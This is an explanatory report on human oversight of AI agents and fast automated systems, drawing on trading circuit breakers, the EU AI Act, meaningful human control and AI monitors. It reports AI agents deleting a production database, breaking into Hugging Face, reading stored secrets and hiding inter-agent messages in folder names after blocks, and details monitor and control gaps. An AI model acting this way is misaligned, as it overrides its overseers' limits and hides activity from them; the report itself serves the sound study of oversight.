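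It is much less clear whether experienced users examine the right actions. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for interruptions. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which is ordinary supervision. Another 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to continue alone. The 9% interruption rate therefore overstates how often users catch mistakes. Anthropic also mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input anyway, and that software is easier to test and review than most other work.

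The agent also often decides when to involve a human. Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions help when the agent recognises that it is unsure, but they don't help with mistakes it makes confidently, such as using one fly to represent the group.

When businesses and developers connect their own software to Claude, people are less involved in more complex work. Anthropic estimates that people had some part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones, and says both figures are probably too high. Complex tasks have more steps, so approving each one is less practical. To supervise well with less involvement, users would need to look harder at the steps that matter, but these figures don't measure whether they do.

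Interrupting would also probably come too late to stop something like the nine-second PocketOS deletion. For such actions, an approval prompt is better protection if the user reads it properly. Anthropic could compare the two styles by planting the same harmful action in the sessions of new and experienced users and counting who stops it in time. Its experiment with the testers planted commands only in approval prompts, so it doesn't show how often people who have turned the prompts off would catch them.

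## Does human control shrink to after-the-fact review and occasional intervention?

Experienced users of coding agents often let the agent run and step in only now and then. Whether they have lost control or found a better way to exercise it depends on what control means. Writers on automation give three main accounts of what happens to human control: it decays, it moves to an earlier stage, or it remains only in name.

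### Does control decay?

On the first answer, people keep the title of supervisor but gradually stop supervising. They act when something catches their attention or after the damage is done, much as in Hollnagel's opportunistic mode. The best argument for this view is that human capacity stays roughly fixed while machine output grows. In a study by He and colleagues, for example, the number of detailed reviews did not rise as reviewers' workload grew. If output doubled every year and capacity stayed the same, a team that examines everything today would examine an eighth of the work in three years.

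The decay argument is convincing about how much people will examine, but the share of actions they examine is a poor measure of their control. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20 degrees decides how warm the house is without ever checking when the boiler fires. The argument is strongest when people can influence the outcome only by examining individual actions, as when a user gives an agent vague instructions and wide permissions.

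### Does control move to goals and design?

The thermostat's owner controls it by setting a goal. According to the second answer, people can control much more complicated machines in the same way, through goals, limits and design, without acting in each cycle.

The fullest version of this answer comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, according to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025). Diplomats took it up but never agreed on a definition. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed one based on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, a person is responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone whose phobia keeps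 them from going outside to help a neighbour fails the first condition, and someone who acts after being brainwashed fails the second.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an automated system as part of the process through which people act. They derive two conditions, both of which a system must meet to be under meaningful human control:

- **Tracking:** the system must demonstrably respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, however much software or machinery lies between people and the outcome.
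- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

Tracking depends on what the system would do if the facts were different. Suppose a commander would call off a strike if there were children at the target. The weapon tracks that reason only if it would detect any children there, would not report children who weren't, and would hold fire when it detected them. A good record is not enough to show this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It did well on the pictures it was given, but it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

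Under tracing, a person can be responsible for a harm because of a decision they made well before it. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the moment of a crash, but is still responsible because they decided to drink.

Neither condition requires a person to act shortly before each outcome. Some critics of autonomous weapons, such as Peter Asaro, consider this essential and want a human decision close in time to every attack. Roorda thinks commanders keep enough control if they follow proper targeting procedures before they launch the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that people can exercise control in advance and from a distance, but they don't think procedures are enough. Suppose the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that allowing for them is the commanders' job, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Nobody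 then has both the understanding and the sense of responsibility that tracing requires, so the weapon is outside meaningful human control even if no one misuses it.

These conditions make the second answer demanding. The PocketOS agent deleted a production database that the founder had an obvious reason to keep, so the deletion failed the tracking condition regardless of the firm's instructions. To govern an agent through goals, a user needs good grounds to think it will keep to them in untested situations. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that this can't be certain and suggest a reliability threshold that depends on the purpose.

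Their account also sets no deadline for updating the agent. If a user changes their mind at noon and the agent gets new instructions at five, it spends the afternoon acting on out-of-date reasons. Liu and Xu cite a definition by Boardman and Butcher that requires people to be able to make informed choices soon enough to influence the system. It makes sense to combine the two accounts, because people can set goals in advance for situations they foresee but still need time to respond to unexpected ones.

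A system that meets both conditions may still do harm. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is in control of it and is therefore to blame.

### Does the supervisor mainly absorb the blame?

On the third answer, the human supervisor's main function is to take the blame when the machine fails. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the supervisor to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. A "moral crumple zone" instead protects the technology's reputation by putting the blame on the nearest human operator, who had only limited control over what happened. Elish also writes that operators tend to become "liability sponges".

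One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and drained the cooling water, but the operators had to infer the water level from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident worse. Newspaper headlines blamed human error, although the operators had acted on false information and the plant's managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident.

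Elish tells a similar story about Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly manually, and the aircraft hit the water 4 minutes and 20 seconds later. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this aircraft.

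The best argument for the third answer is that automation can take over most of the control while the rules about responsibility stay the same. US aviation rules have for decades made the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, although software now does most of the flying. Elish also notes that regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, only the pilot can officially have failed.

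These cases don't show that human control is usually nominal. The crew of Flight 447 had time to recover from the stall, and Elish acknowledges that they had enough information to do so. Elish studies how the public, mainly in the United States, assigns blame, and a few famous accidents can't show how often that blame is misplaced. Elish also gives a counterexample in which press reports blamed the computer, after a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had traced the fault to the software.

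The trading accidents also count against a general version of the claim. American regulators fined Knight Capital, and British regulators fined Citigroup, for poor controls. Regulators with time stamps and months to investigate may be less likely to blame only the nearest operator than reporters are in the first week. The third answer is most useful as a warning about particular jobs. If a supervisor can't see what the machine is doing or can't stop it, holding them responsible for its actions is unfair and does little to make anyone safer.

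### How does oversight differ from control?

Part of the disagreement comes from using "oversight" and "control" interchangeably. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish them by timing and purpose. Control means preventing failures through practical measures before or during operation, such as programmed limits or required approval by someone able to judge the action. Oversight means reviewing what has already happened, or setting policy for the people who run the system, in order to find and repair failures and give people reasons to avoid future ones.

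Some oversight happens while the system runs. A user who watches an agent and can interrupt it is doing what Manheim and Homewood call active oversight, which prevents harm only if it leads to timely control. They consider active oversight impossible for a car's fuel injection because it happens too fast. They also consider it of little value for code changes in complex systems, because even the developers often don't understand what a change will affect.

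They also show that whether a check counts as oversight or control depends on where the system ends. An inspector at the end of an automated production line looks at finished goods. This is oversight of the machine, which has already made the product, but control from the customer's side, because the faulty product never leaves the factory. An inspection can therefore come after the action but before the harm, and its timing relative to the harm matters more for safety.

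Manheim and Homewood suggest a simple measure of how well supervision works:

effectiveness = share of actions covered × share of failures detected × share of detected failures remedied.

If reviewers check half the actions, recognise 60% of the failures among them and correct 90% of those, they correct 27% of all failures. A firm that reports only that a human reviews its AI system's work has disclosed at most the share of actions reviewed.

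### When can later review govern the next cycle?

Review after the fact can change what the machine does next, though it can't prevent the action under review. A shop manager who reads last week's sales and changes this week's order is controlling the stock in this way. This works when mistakes are small, repeated, reversible and traceable.

An organisation can carry on after a small mistake and correct it. Repetition matters because people can apply what they learn from one case to the next. Late discovery does little harm if a mistake can be reversed, or at least compensated for with money. A mistake is traceable if the reviewer can find out what went wrong and somebody then has the power to change it.

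Speed affects the cost of waiting. For a repeated mistake that begins just after a review,

harm before correction = harm per mistake × mistakes between reviews × average number of reviews needed to find the fault.

Suppose a billing agent overcharges 200 customers a week by €3 each. A reviewer checks once a week and has an even chance of spotting the fault each time, so finding it takes two reviews on average. By then the overcharges reach €1,200, which the firm can refund. If the agent works 100 times as fast and the reviewer still checks weekly, they reach €120,000. Repeated mistakes are only manageable if they are spread over several reviews. Knight Capital's router repeated the same mistake in millions of trades within 45 minutes.

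Records that the system has influenced can also mislead reviewers. Manheim and Homewood cite research on software that predicts where crime will occur. If police send more officers to the predicted areas, those officers record more crime there, and the new records appear to confirm the prediction. A coding agent that writes its own tests could cause a similar problem, because a misunderstanding in the code may reappear in the tests.

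If one action decides the outcome, review after the fact can't control that outcome. It may still help control risk in general, because it can give managers a reason to take precautions, stop the same failure from recurring and warn other firms. Air accident investigators, for example, can make later flights safer even though they are too late to save the passengers on the flight that crashed.

### When is an occasional look enough?

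Opportunistic intervention works as a form of sampling, rather than by luck, if a fault lasts long enough for someone to look while it can still be corrected, and if harmful actions are at least as likely as harmless ones to attract attention.

Suppose a supervisor examines the 5% of actions that look odd. If harmful actions look no odder than the rest, the supervisor sees 5% of them. If they are ten times as likely to look odd, the supervisor sees close to half. But if an agent gives its most confident explanations for its worst mistakes, the supervisor will see fewer than 5%. Passi and Singh describe a case of this kind, a fruit-fly calculation whose result fell within the permitted range and looked fine.

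A team can find out which situation it is in by also reviewing a small random sample of changes. Say an agent makes 1,000 changes a week. Reviewers examine the 50 that catch their attention and find ten faults. They then pick 50 of the other 950 at random and find two more. At that rate, about 38 of the 950 are faulty, so the reviewers' first check found ten of about 48 faults, or 21%. The estimate is rough because it depends on only two faults, and it leaves out faults that the reviewers can't recognise. It is still far better than judging by the first ten faults alone, which could have looked like a good result.

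Checking even a good sample of an AI's actions offers little protection against a single disastrous command, because a supervisor would have to be lucky to look at the screen just before it runs.

### A crash, a missile, an intrusion and a code review

The conditions for useful review give different results for four cases described earlier.

| Case | Harm per action | Repeats spread over several reviews | Reversible | Traceable |
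| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Market crash of 2010 | Usually small | No, most came within minutes | Only trades at extreme prices | Yes, but slowly |
| Missile engagement | Can be fatal | Rarely | No | Yes, but slowly |
| Multi-day agent intrusion | Mostly small | Yes | Passwords yes, stolen data no | Poorly at first |
| Routine code review | Usually small | Yes | Usually | Yes, through the version history |

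Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, use the 2010 crash as an example of insufficient control, because trading programs work at a speed and scale that people can't manage. They add that regulators introduced new rules afterwards. Review gave people some control over future crashes, but it came too late for anyone who sold near the bottom and whose trades were not cancelled. The fund's staff were also unlikely to recognize the effect of their own program from an occasional look at the falling prices.

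After-the-fact review is least useful for missile defense. The two Patriot shootdowns of 2003 were ten days apart, and Britain didn't publish its findings on the first until the following year. Even a quick review might not have prevented the second, because the two systems had made different mistakes. Occasional checks can't help in an engagement that lasts a minute, so any meaningful human control has to come mainly from choices people make before the attack.

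The intrusion into Hugging Face lasted long enough for both review and occasional checks to work. OpenAI's staff spotted early warnings but let the tests continue, so the failure was in the last factor of Manheim and Homewood's formula. OpenAI later learned from a call about stolen passwords that its own agents were responsible, which was luck rather than sampling.

Routine code review meets all four conditions fairly well. A team can merge most changes after light checks, watch for problems and undo the bad ones. Later reviewers have an advantage because they can see effects that the change's author may not have been able to predict. The exceptions are changes that can leak private data, open a security hole or delete something without a backup. One such change can do lasting harm before the next review, so a team needs to identify these changes before merging them.

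### What does Article 14 require?

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use" (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 14 Human Oversight*). High-risk systems include those used in recruitment, education and credit scoring, as well as safety components of certain regulated products. Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

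As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person who oversees the system must be able to do five things, which the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* sets out in detail:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for signs of trouble
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
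- intervene in its operation, or stop it so that it comes to a safe halt.

No provider has to comply with Article 14 yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, but the EU postponed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amending law was in force by late July. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in the listed fields, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products.

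Even then, it probably won't cover any of the four cases above. The AI Act excludes military systems and generally excludes testing before a product goes on the market, and its list of high-risk uses doesn't include share trading. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) places coding agents under the Act's transparency rules, not in the high-risk category. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) likewise finds that AI agents are not necessarily high-risk. An agent that screens job applicants would be high-risk.

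### Could later review satisfy Article 14?

No court has yet had to decide this, but the law's wording suggests that after-the-fact review can be only part of human oversight. The law requires oversight while the system is in use, which does not mean approving every action. The power to "reverse" an output also implies that a person may sometimes correct a decision after the system has made it. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context, which leaves room for lighter checks where mistakes are easy to undo. But a provider that offered only a monthly audit would presumably fail to comply, because the overseer must also be able to intervene in the system or stop it.

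When an AI system rejects job applicants, a recruiter who checks the rejections every Friday can reinstate a good candidate if the job is still open, so later review can prevent most of the harm. But the same check comes too late for many candidates if the employer fills jobs within two days.

Some harms only become visible in later review. *Human oversight of AI systems*, published by In Principle, describes a system that decides on employees' pay rises, where the overseer checks that the overall pattern stays within a set level of parity rather than analysing individual decisions. A reviewer who looked at one pay rise at a time might never notice that women were getting smaller ones. This is a good use of retrospective review if the employer can still correct the pay.

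Agents will be harder to fit into these rules. Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act's approach to oversight is poorly suited to systems meant to work largely without people. Nannini and colleagues argue that standards for Article 14 will have to address the gap in oversight when an agent takes many steps on its own. They report that the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specific to agents by early 2026.

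The duty could also create the crumple zones that Elish describes. *Better together*, an article on oversight and fairness in the AI Act, gives accountability as one argument for human oversight, because it assigns responsibility to a person where the AI system can't be liable. That is fair only if the person has real power over the system. In a chapter that Universiteit Leiden (2026) summarises, the legal scholar Melanie Fink judges whether oversight is effective by the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment. Fink warns against assuming that a human in the loop automatically makes decisions safer or fairer.

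Regulators will therefore need to distinguish effective oversight from nominal approval. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. An inspector with a checklist could confirm that a recruitment system has a stop button and a trained overseer. The inspector could test whether the overseer would intervene by planting unjustified rejections among the real ones and counting how many the overseer reverses before the job is filled.

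## Can people govern a fast loop through limits set in advance?

When harm comes too quickly for anyone to correct it later, people have to make the important decisions before the machine starts. They can choose preset limits, which software enforces at the machine's speed, so nobody has to react in time. They can arrange a default stop, which halts the machine unless somebody finds good reason to let it continue, so people who respond late lose work rather than control. Or they can slow the machine down to give themselves more time to respond. Most of the evidence comes from financial markets, where regulators rewrote many rules after the crash of May 2010.

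### Preset limits in trading

US regulators set limits for brokers, for individual shares and for the whole market. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5 for brokers in November 2010, and Knight Capital broke it in 2012. Under the rule, a broker with direct access to an exchange must check every order before it gets there. Its software must reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, and orders whose price or size looks like a mistake. Before the rule, some brokers let customers send unchecked orders straight to exchanges under the broker's name.

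Individual shares have had price bands since 2013, which work like this:

1. Software calculates the share's average price over the previous five minutes.
2. It sets a band around that average, usually 5% either side for large companies.
3. Exchanges refuse trades outside the band.
4. If the price stays stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes.

The bands apply on every US exchange, so orders can't simply move to another one, as they did in 2010.

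A market-wide rule stops all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close. A 13% fall stops it for another 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends the day's trading. The version in force in 2010 required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones. The Dow fell a little over 9% during the crash, so the rule did not stop trading.

The European Union puts more of the duty on trading firms, through the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017). The text that the European Commission (2016) adopted includes these requirements:

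| Requirement | What it does |
| --- | --- |
| Limits before launch | Cap the number, price and value of a new program's orders, and the positions it may build up |
| Checks on each order | Block orders with an abnormal price, value or volume |
| Limit on repetition | Disables a strategy after a set number of trades until a designated person turns it back on |
| Real-time alerts | Warn staff within five seconds of the event |
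| Kill function | Cancels all orders that have not yet traded |

The limit on repetition would have helped in Knight's accident, in which the router made nearly 1,500 trades a second. If Knight had set the limit at 10,000 trades (an invented figure), the software would have disabled the router in about seven seconds, without anyone needing to know what Power Peg was. At the average loss of $10 million a minute, Knight would have lost a little over $1 million instead of $460 million.

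The five-second requirement is of limited help because it covers only how quickly the machine must detect a problem. Staff must then respond "in a timely manner", but the regulation gives no specific time limit. At Citigroup in 2022, one desk received 284 alerts in six seconds and did not pass them on.

The kill function also does not undo completed trades. To use it selectively, a firm has to know which program, trader or client sent each order, and the regulation requires firms to be able to identify this. Firms must also regularly test that people with enough authority can reach one another in an emergency.

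### Default stops

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI changed what staff should do when they are unsure. Its plan of August 2026 works as follows:

1. Automated monitors examine the agents' reasoning and actions for signs of trouble, such as attempts to get around safeguards.
2. The monitoring system notifies staff, ideally within 30 minutes of finding something. The most serious alerts page somebody at any hour.
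3. The people it pages investigate, and may end the experiment at once.
4. If they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
5. If nobody answers within a short time, software will terminate the run. OpenAI was still building this part when it published the plan.

The plan reverses the burden of proof. On 27 June, on-call staff decided they did not have to stop the test. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alert was false to keep it running. That would have been difficult, because they had traced the alert to agents using a shared service to reach other parts of the network.

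Staff could still make the same mistake under the rule. They could decide that an agent in a hacking test is supposed to scan networks, and so call the alert a false positive. To prevent this, OpenAI would have to specify which behaviour counts as a real problem even during a hacking test. OpenAI says it is developing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate.

The time limits are also long for a fast agent. If notification and investigation each take 30 minutes, agents can run for an hour after the monitors find something. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets in the five hours and 34 minutes before staff began stopping them. At an even pace, that is about 170 an hour, so the rule would have prevented roughly four-fifths of those reads. It could not stop a nine-second deletion.

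Automatic termination matters most at night and on weekends. Without it, the agents keep running after a missed page until somebody looks. Train makers solved a similar problem with the dead man's handle, which applies the brakes if the driver lets go.

### Slowing a market down

Most exchanges handle orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. When news changes a share's value, traders race to accept old offers before the people who made them can withdraw them. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposed that exchanges instead use frequent batch auctions, which collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and match them all at a single price.

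Suppose good news about a company has just come out. Six traders have orders in the same batch, each for 100 shares. One seller has not yet reacted to the news and still offers shares at $10.00.

| Most that each buyer will pay | Least that each seller will accept |
| --- | --- |
| $10.10 | $10.00 |
| $10.08 | $10.05 |
| $10.03 | $10.09 |

In continuous trading, the fastest buyer would get the slow seller's shares for $10.00. In a batch auction, the exchange looks for a price at which buyers want as many shares as sellers offer. Any price from $10.05 to $10.08 works, with 200 shares on each side. If the exchange picks $10.06, the top two buyers and top two sellers in the table all trade at that price. The slow seller gets six cents more per share, and no buyer gains anything by arriving first.

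*Libra* (2019) gives a formula for a trader who is always slightly slower than one rival:

slower trader's chance of winning = ½ × (batch length − delay) / batch length.

A trader who is one millisecond behind would lose every race in continuous trading. The same trader would win 25% of races with two-millisecond batches, about 33% with three-millisecond batches, and 49.5% with 100-millisecond batches.

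A tenth of a second is far too short for a person to supervise anything, but batches may help indirectly by removing a reason to skip safety checks. In a letter to the CFTC, the US futures regulator, Budish, Cramton and Shim argued that traders would no longer have a reason to make their code less robust for the sake of speed. In continuous trading, a firm that runs a one-millisecond check may lose every close race. With batches every tenth of a second, the check would make the firm miss a batch only about one time in a hundred. They also expected batches to leave more orders available at each price, which would make very short crashes less likely.

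*From Walras' auctioneer to continuous time double auctions* (2015) argues that batches would do little to stabilize a market. In its model, a batch reduces an order's effect only if the order is smaller than the volume that normally trades during one interval, so the market would have to clear about once an hour to become noticeably more stable. In the 2010 crash, for example, about 30,000 contracts traded each minute, so a batch of a tenth of a second would have held about 50, while the fund's program sold about 2,700 a minute for 13 minutes. Hourly auctions would cause another problem, because traders would probably set up other markets to trade in between.

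Batches also disadvantage people who have good reason to hurry. According to *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026), everyone has to wait for the auction, and nobody can be sure that their order will go through.

When *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) reviewed the proposal to replace continuous trading with batch auctions, major exchanges had not adopted it. Some European exchanges run similar auctions alongside continuous trading, and those auctions have gained business since 2022. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a different method at the American exchange IEX, which delays every incoming order by 350 millionths of a second. Neither method slows the market as a whole, because traders who want more speed can trade elsewhere.

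### Holding one action while an agent continues

Slowing every action of an AI agent would waste most of the benefit of using one. Staged execution slows only the dangerous ones. Nannini and colleagues list ways in which agents change the world outside their own software, including sending emails, carrying out transactions and modifying databases. A company could let an agent do the reversible ones freely and hold the irreversible ones like this:

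1. The agent requests an action, such as deleting a database.
2. Software outside the agent recognises the action as irreversible and holds it.
3. The agent continues with work that doesn't depend on the result.
4. A person approves or refuses the request. If nobody answers by a deadline, the software refuses it.
5. Before carrying out an approved action, the software checks that the situation hasn't changed since the request.

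The delay is then much shorter than the person's response time:

added delay = time until the person answers − time the agent spends on independent work.

Suppose the user takes ten minutes to answer, and the agent has 80 independent actions left at 4.5 seconds each. These take six minutes, so the agent loses only four minutes. With 134 or more independent actions, it would lose no time.

The agent must not build on an action that is still waiting for approval. If it asks to delete a database and spends the ten-minute wait writing code that assumes the database is gone, the user will be reluctant to refuse because that would waste the work. Some work that looks independent of the pending action may still depend on it.

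The software also has to recognise the dangerous action, which an agent may include in an ordinary-looking script. Enforcing the hold where the action takes place is therefore safer. In the PocketOS case, the cloud provider could have held any request to delete a production database, whichever program sent it.

### The trading halts of 24 August 2015

US price bands had their first severe test on Monday 24 August 2015, after markets fell in China and other countries. According to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), the E-Mini had dropped 5%, its limit, before the stock market opened at 9:30. It could trade no lower, so traders could no longer use it to judge how much further shares might fall.

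The worst trouble was in exchange-traded funds (ETFs). An ETF holds a basket of shares and trades like a share. Its price normally stays close to the basket's value because traders buy the fund when it becomes too cheap and sell the shares it holds. SEC economists found that the prices of 302 of the 1,569 ETFs trading that morning, or 19%, moved far enough to trigger a pause.

The magazine Financial Advisor reports more than 1,000 trading halts in 327 exchange-traded products, which include ETFs and some other products. On average, each product was halted more than three times and went over 15 minutes without trading. Markets Media quotes SEC chair Mary Jo White as saying that some products appeared to have traded far below the value of their holdings.

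The pauses may have contributed to those low prices. A trader who buys a cheap fund wants to sell the shares it holds at the same time, and can't do so while some are paused. A limit that is sensible for one share can therefore disrupt trades that involve many.

It is uncertain how much of the damage the pauses caused. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports that trading rules and opening procedures made matters worse. Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings on the SEC's August 24 Data Dump*, says the same SEC document contains little or no conjecture. Financial Advisor also mentions orders to sell at any price, which pushed prices down further. Novick, De Jesus and colleagues (2015), writing for BlackRock, which sells ETFs, point out that the market worked for most of the day despite record trading.

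Regulators would have had trouble predicting which funds would pause. The SEC economists found that a fund's size, usual trading volume and usual volatility did not appear to predict whether it would pause. A model with four measures perfectly separated 20 very similar funds into those that paused and those that didn't, but these measures included sudden jumps in volume and drops in available orders, which nobody could have known when setting the bands.

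### Why China's market breaker lasted four days

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 4 January 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move would stop it for the day.

The index reached both limits on the first day. On 7 January it fell 5% within about 13 minutes of the opening. When trading resumed, the loss reached 7% in about two more minutes, so investors had less than 15 minutes of trading all day. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening.

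Economists call the likely problem the magnet effect. Investors who fear that a halt will trap them until the next day have a reason to sell before it starts, and by selling they bring the halt closer. An investor should sell at once if

chance of being trapped × expected further loss > price given up by selling now.

Suppose an investor trapped by a trading halt would expect to lose a further 4%. If the chance of being trapped is 50%, it makes sense to sell for up to 2% less than the shares are worth. If the chance is only 5%, that limit falls to 0.2%. Selling also makes a halt more likely, which gives other investors more reason to sell.

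China's two limits were only two percentage points apart, so the first halt served as a warning that trading might soon end for the day. The first two US limits are six points apart, and the limit that ends trading for the day is 20%. In March 2020 the US market hit its 7% limit on four days and never reached the second limit of 13%. This suggests wider gaps help, although the two markets differed in many other ways.

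The breaker was probably not the only reason for the fall in China. Investors also expected large shareholders to sell once a temporary ban on their sales ended on 8 January, and the index fell about another 5% on 11 January, when no breaker was in force. The regulator said the breaker was not the main cause of the fall but had done more harm than good.

### What if nobody foresaw the harm?

People can set limits only on things they have thought of. OpenAI had this problem in early July 2026, when it discovered that agents had taken over its shared software service. Staff blocked the routes the agents had used and restricted the types of request they could make. The agents had been leaving one another messages in files. In the rebuilt service, they put the messages in folder names instead.

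The best reply is to limit what a machine can reach rather than try to list every way it might misbehave. OpenAI now says it is restricting its research systems to a small set of approved outside destinations. A limit like this also covers routes nobody has imagined, as long as the agents can't get around it. But it also blocks some useful work, and staff have to decide which exceptions to allow.

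Limits also need regular review. The EU regulation requires trading firms to review their systems every year and to test whether their controls can handle twice the highest volume of the past six months. An annual review is slow for AI agents, whose abilities can change with each new model.

### False stops and pressure to loosen the limits

A cautious limit will sometimes stop harmless activity. Suppose OpenAI's monitors raise 20 serious alerts a week. Staff clear 16 of them within half an hour, and the other four lead to pauses. At an invented cost of $50,000 per pause, that comes to about $10.4 million a year. If an attack on another company costs $10 million, the limit pays for itself only if it prevents slightly more than one attack a year.

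The calculation changes if engineers can save an agent's work and resume it later. If a pause then costs only $5,000, preventing one attack in about ten years is enough. Spending money on cheaper stops is often better than spending it on more accurate alarms, because cheap stops also help with problems the alarm designers didn't foresee.

Frequent false stops may also lead staff to clear alerts without investigating them properly, just as users approve permission prompts by reflex. Managers could check for this by planting a few alerts that staff should not clear.

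Competition adds to the pressure to loosen limits. A trading firm with tight limits will miss some profitable trades that its rivals make, and an AI company that pauses often will finish its tests later. Each change may look reasonable, especially after a long period without accidents.

Regulators can reduce this pressure by giving every competitor the same limit. No exchange loses business because of US price bands, since the same bands apply on every exchange. Regulators can also make exceptions harder to grant. Under the EU regulation, a firm may override its own controls to send a blocked order, but only temporarily, for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. Its risk managers must verify the decision and a designated person must authorise it.

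### Time to build and time to check

AI laboratories may also develop new models faster than anyone can examine them. In October 2026, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, proposed that each laboratory publish two numbers for every new generation of its models:

- **Time to build:** how long the laboratory took from the start of training until the system was ready for release.
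- **Time to check:** how long an independent team with full access took to complete a review whose contents it had fixed beforehand.

Suppose a laboratory builds a generation every four months and each review takes five. After a year it has built three generations, and a single review team has finished reviewing one. A second team would prevent the backlog from growing, but each review would still take five months, so the laboratory would start training the third generation in month 8, a month before the review of the first ended.

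Rosenbacke and colleagues treat checking that takes longer than building as a warning that a laboratory may be accumulating "review debt", meaning unresolved questions about one generation that it carries into the next. They don't claim that control is lost as soon as this happens. Under their proposal, each laboratory would also publish a rule, fixed in advance, for what reviewers must finish before its next major step. This rule would be the preset limit, and the building and checking times would show how much pressure it was under.

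A laboratory could easily manipulate the numbers by starting the clock late on building, or by defining the review so narrowly that it ends early. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect this, and want an independent supervisor to time both the building and the review and keep the original records. They also accept that a review's length does not show how good it is. Nobody has tried the scheme with AI laboratories, and three of its four proposers work on tools for this kind of review, so they have an interest in its adoption.

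The main objection is that one laboratory can't slow the others. If it pauses alone, it may lose its place at the frontier without making the world any safer. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow its progress, and the heads of several rival laboratories supported him, but their agreement doesn't give any laboratory a reason to slow down first.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that laboratories publish their numbers first and agree to binding stops later. A single laboratory can publish immediately, without slowing down or revealing how its models work. The stops would be set out in a contract that, like many treaties, takes effect only once a set number of parties have signed. They concede that a contract would not bind unwilling laboratories and that lasting control would need laws.

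This is a reasonable answer to the disadvantage of going first, but the objection still largely holds during the first stage, when a laboratory could publish a widening gap every few months and carry on. Rosenbacke and colleagues hope that customers and investors would then apply pressure, yet they also describe investors as betting on speed. US regulators could impose price bands because they had authority over every exchange in the country. No regulator has that authority over AI laboratories in different countries, so governments would have to agree to enforce a binding version together.

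## Can other machines supervise at machine speed?

It is easy to write a rule that caps how many orders a trading program sends, but much harder to write one that determines whether the user wanted a folder deleted. AI companies now leave some of these judgements to a second AI model, called a monitor. The monitor reads each action the agent proposes, and in some designs the agent's written reasoning too. It then allows the action, blocks it or refers it to a person. A monitor can check far more actions than a person can, but it makes mistakes, and a person still has to decide the cases it refers.

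### How the deployed monitors work

In April 2026 OpenAI released a monitor called Auto-review for Codex, its coding agent. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, explain that Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands. The monitor checks only actions that would cross the sandbox's boundary:

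1. Codex asks to do something outside the sandbox, such as contacting a website.
2. A separate AI agent considers what the user asked for, the security policy and the likely effects.
3. If it approves the request, the action goes ahead.
4. If it refuses, it gives a reason, and Codex looks for a safer way or asks the user.
5. After repeated refusals, the software stops the run.

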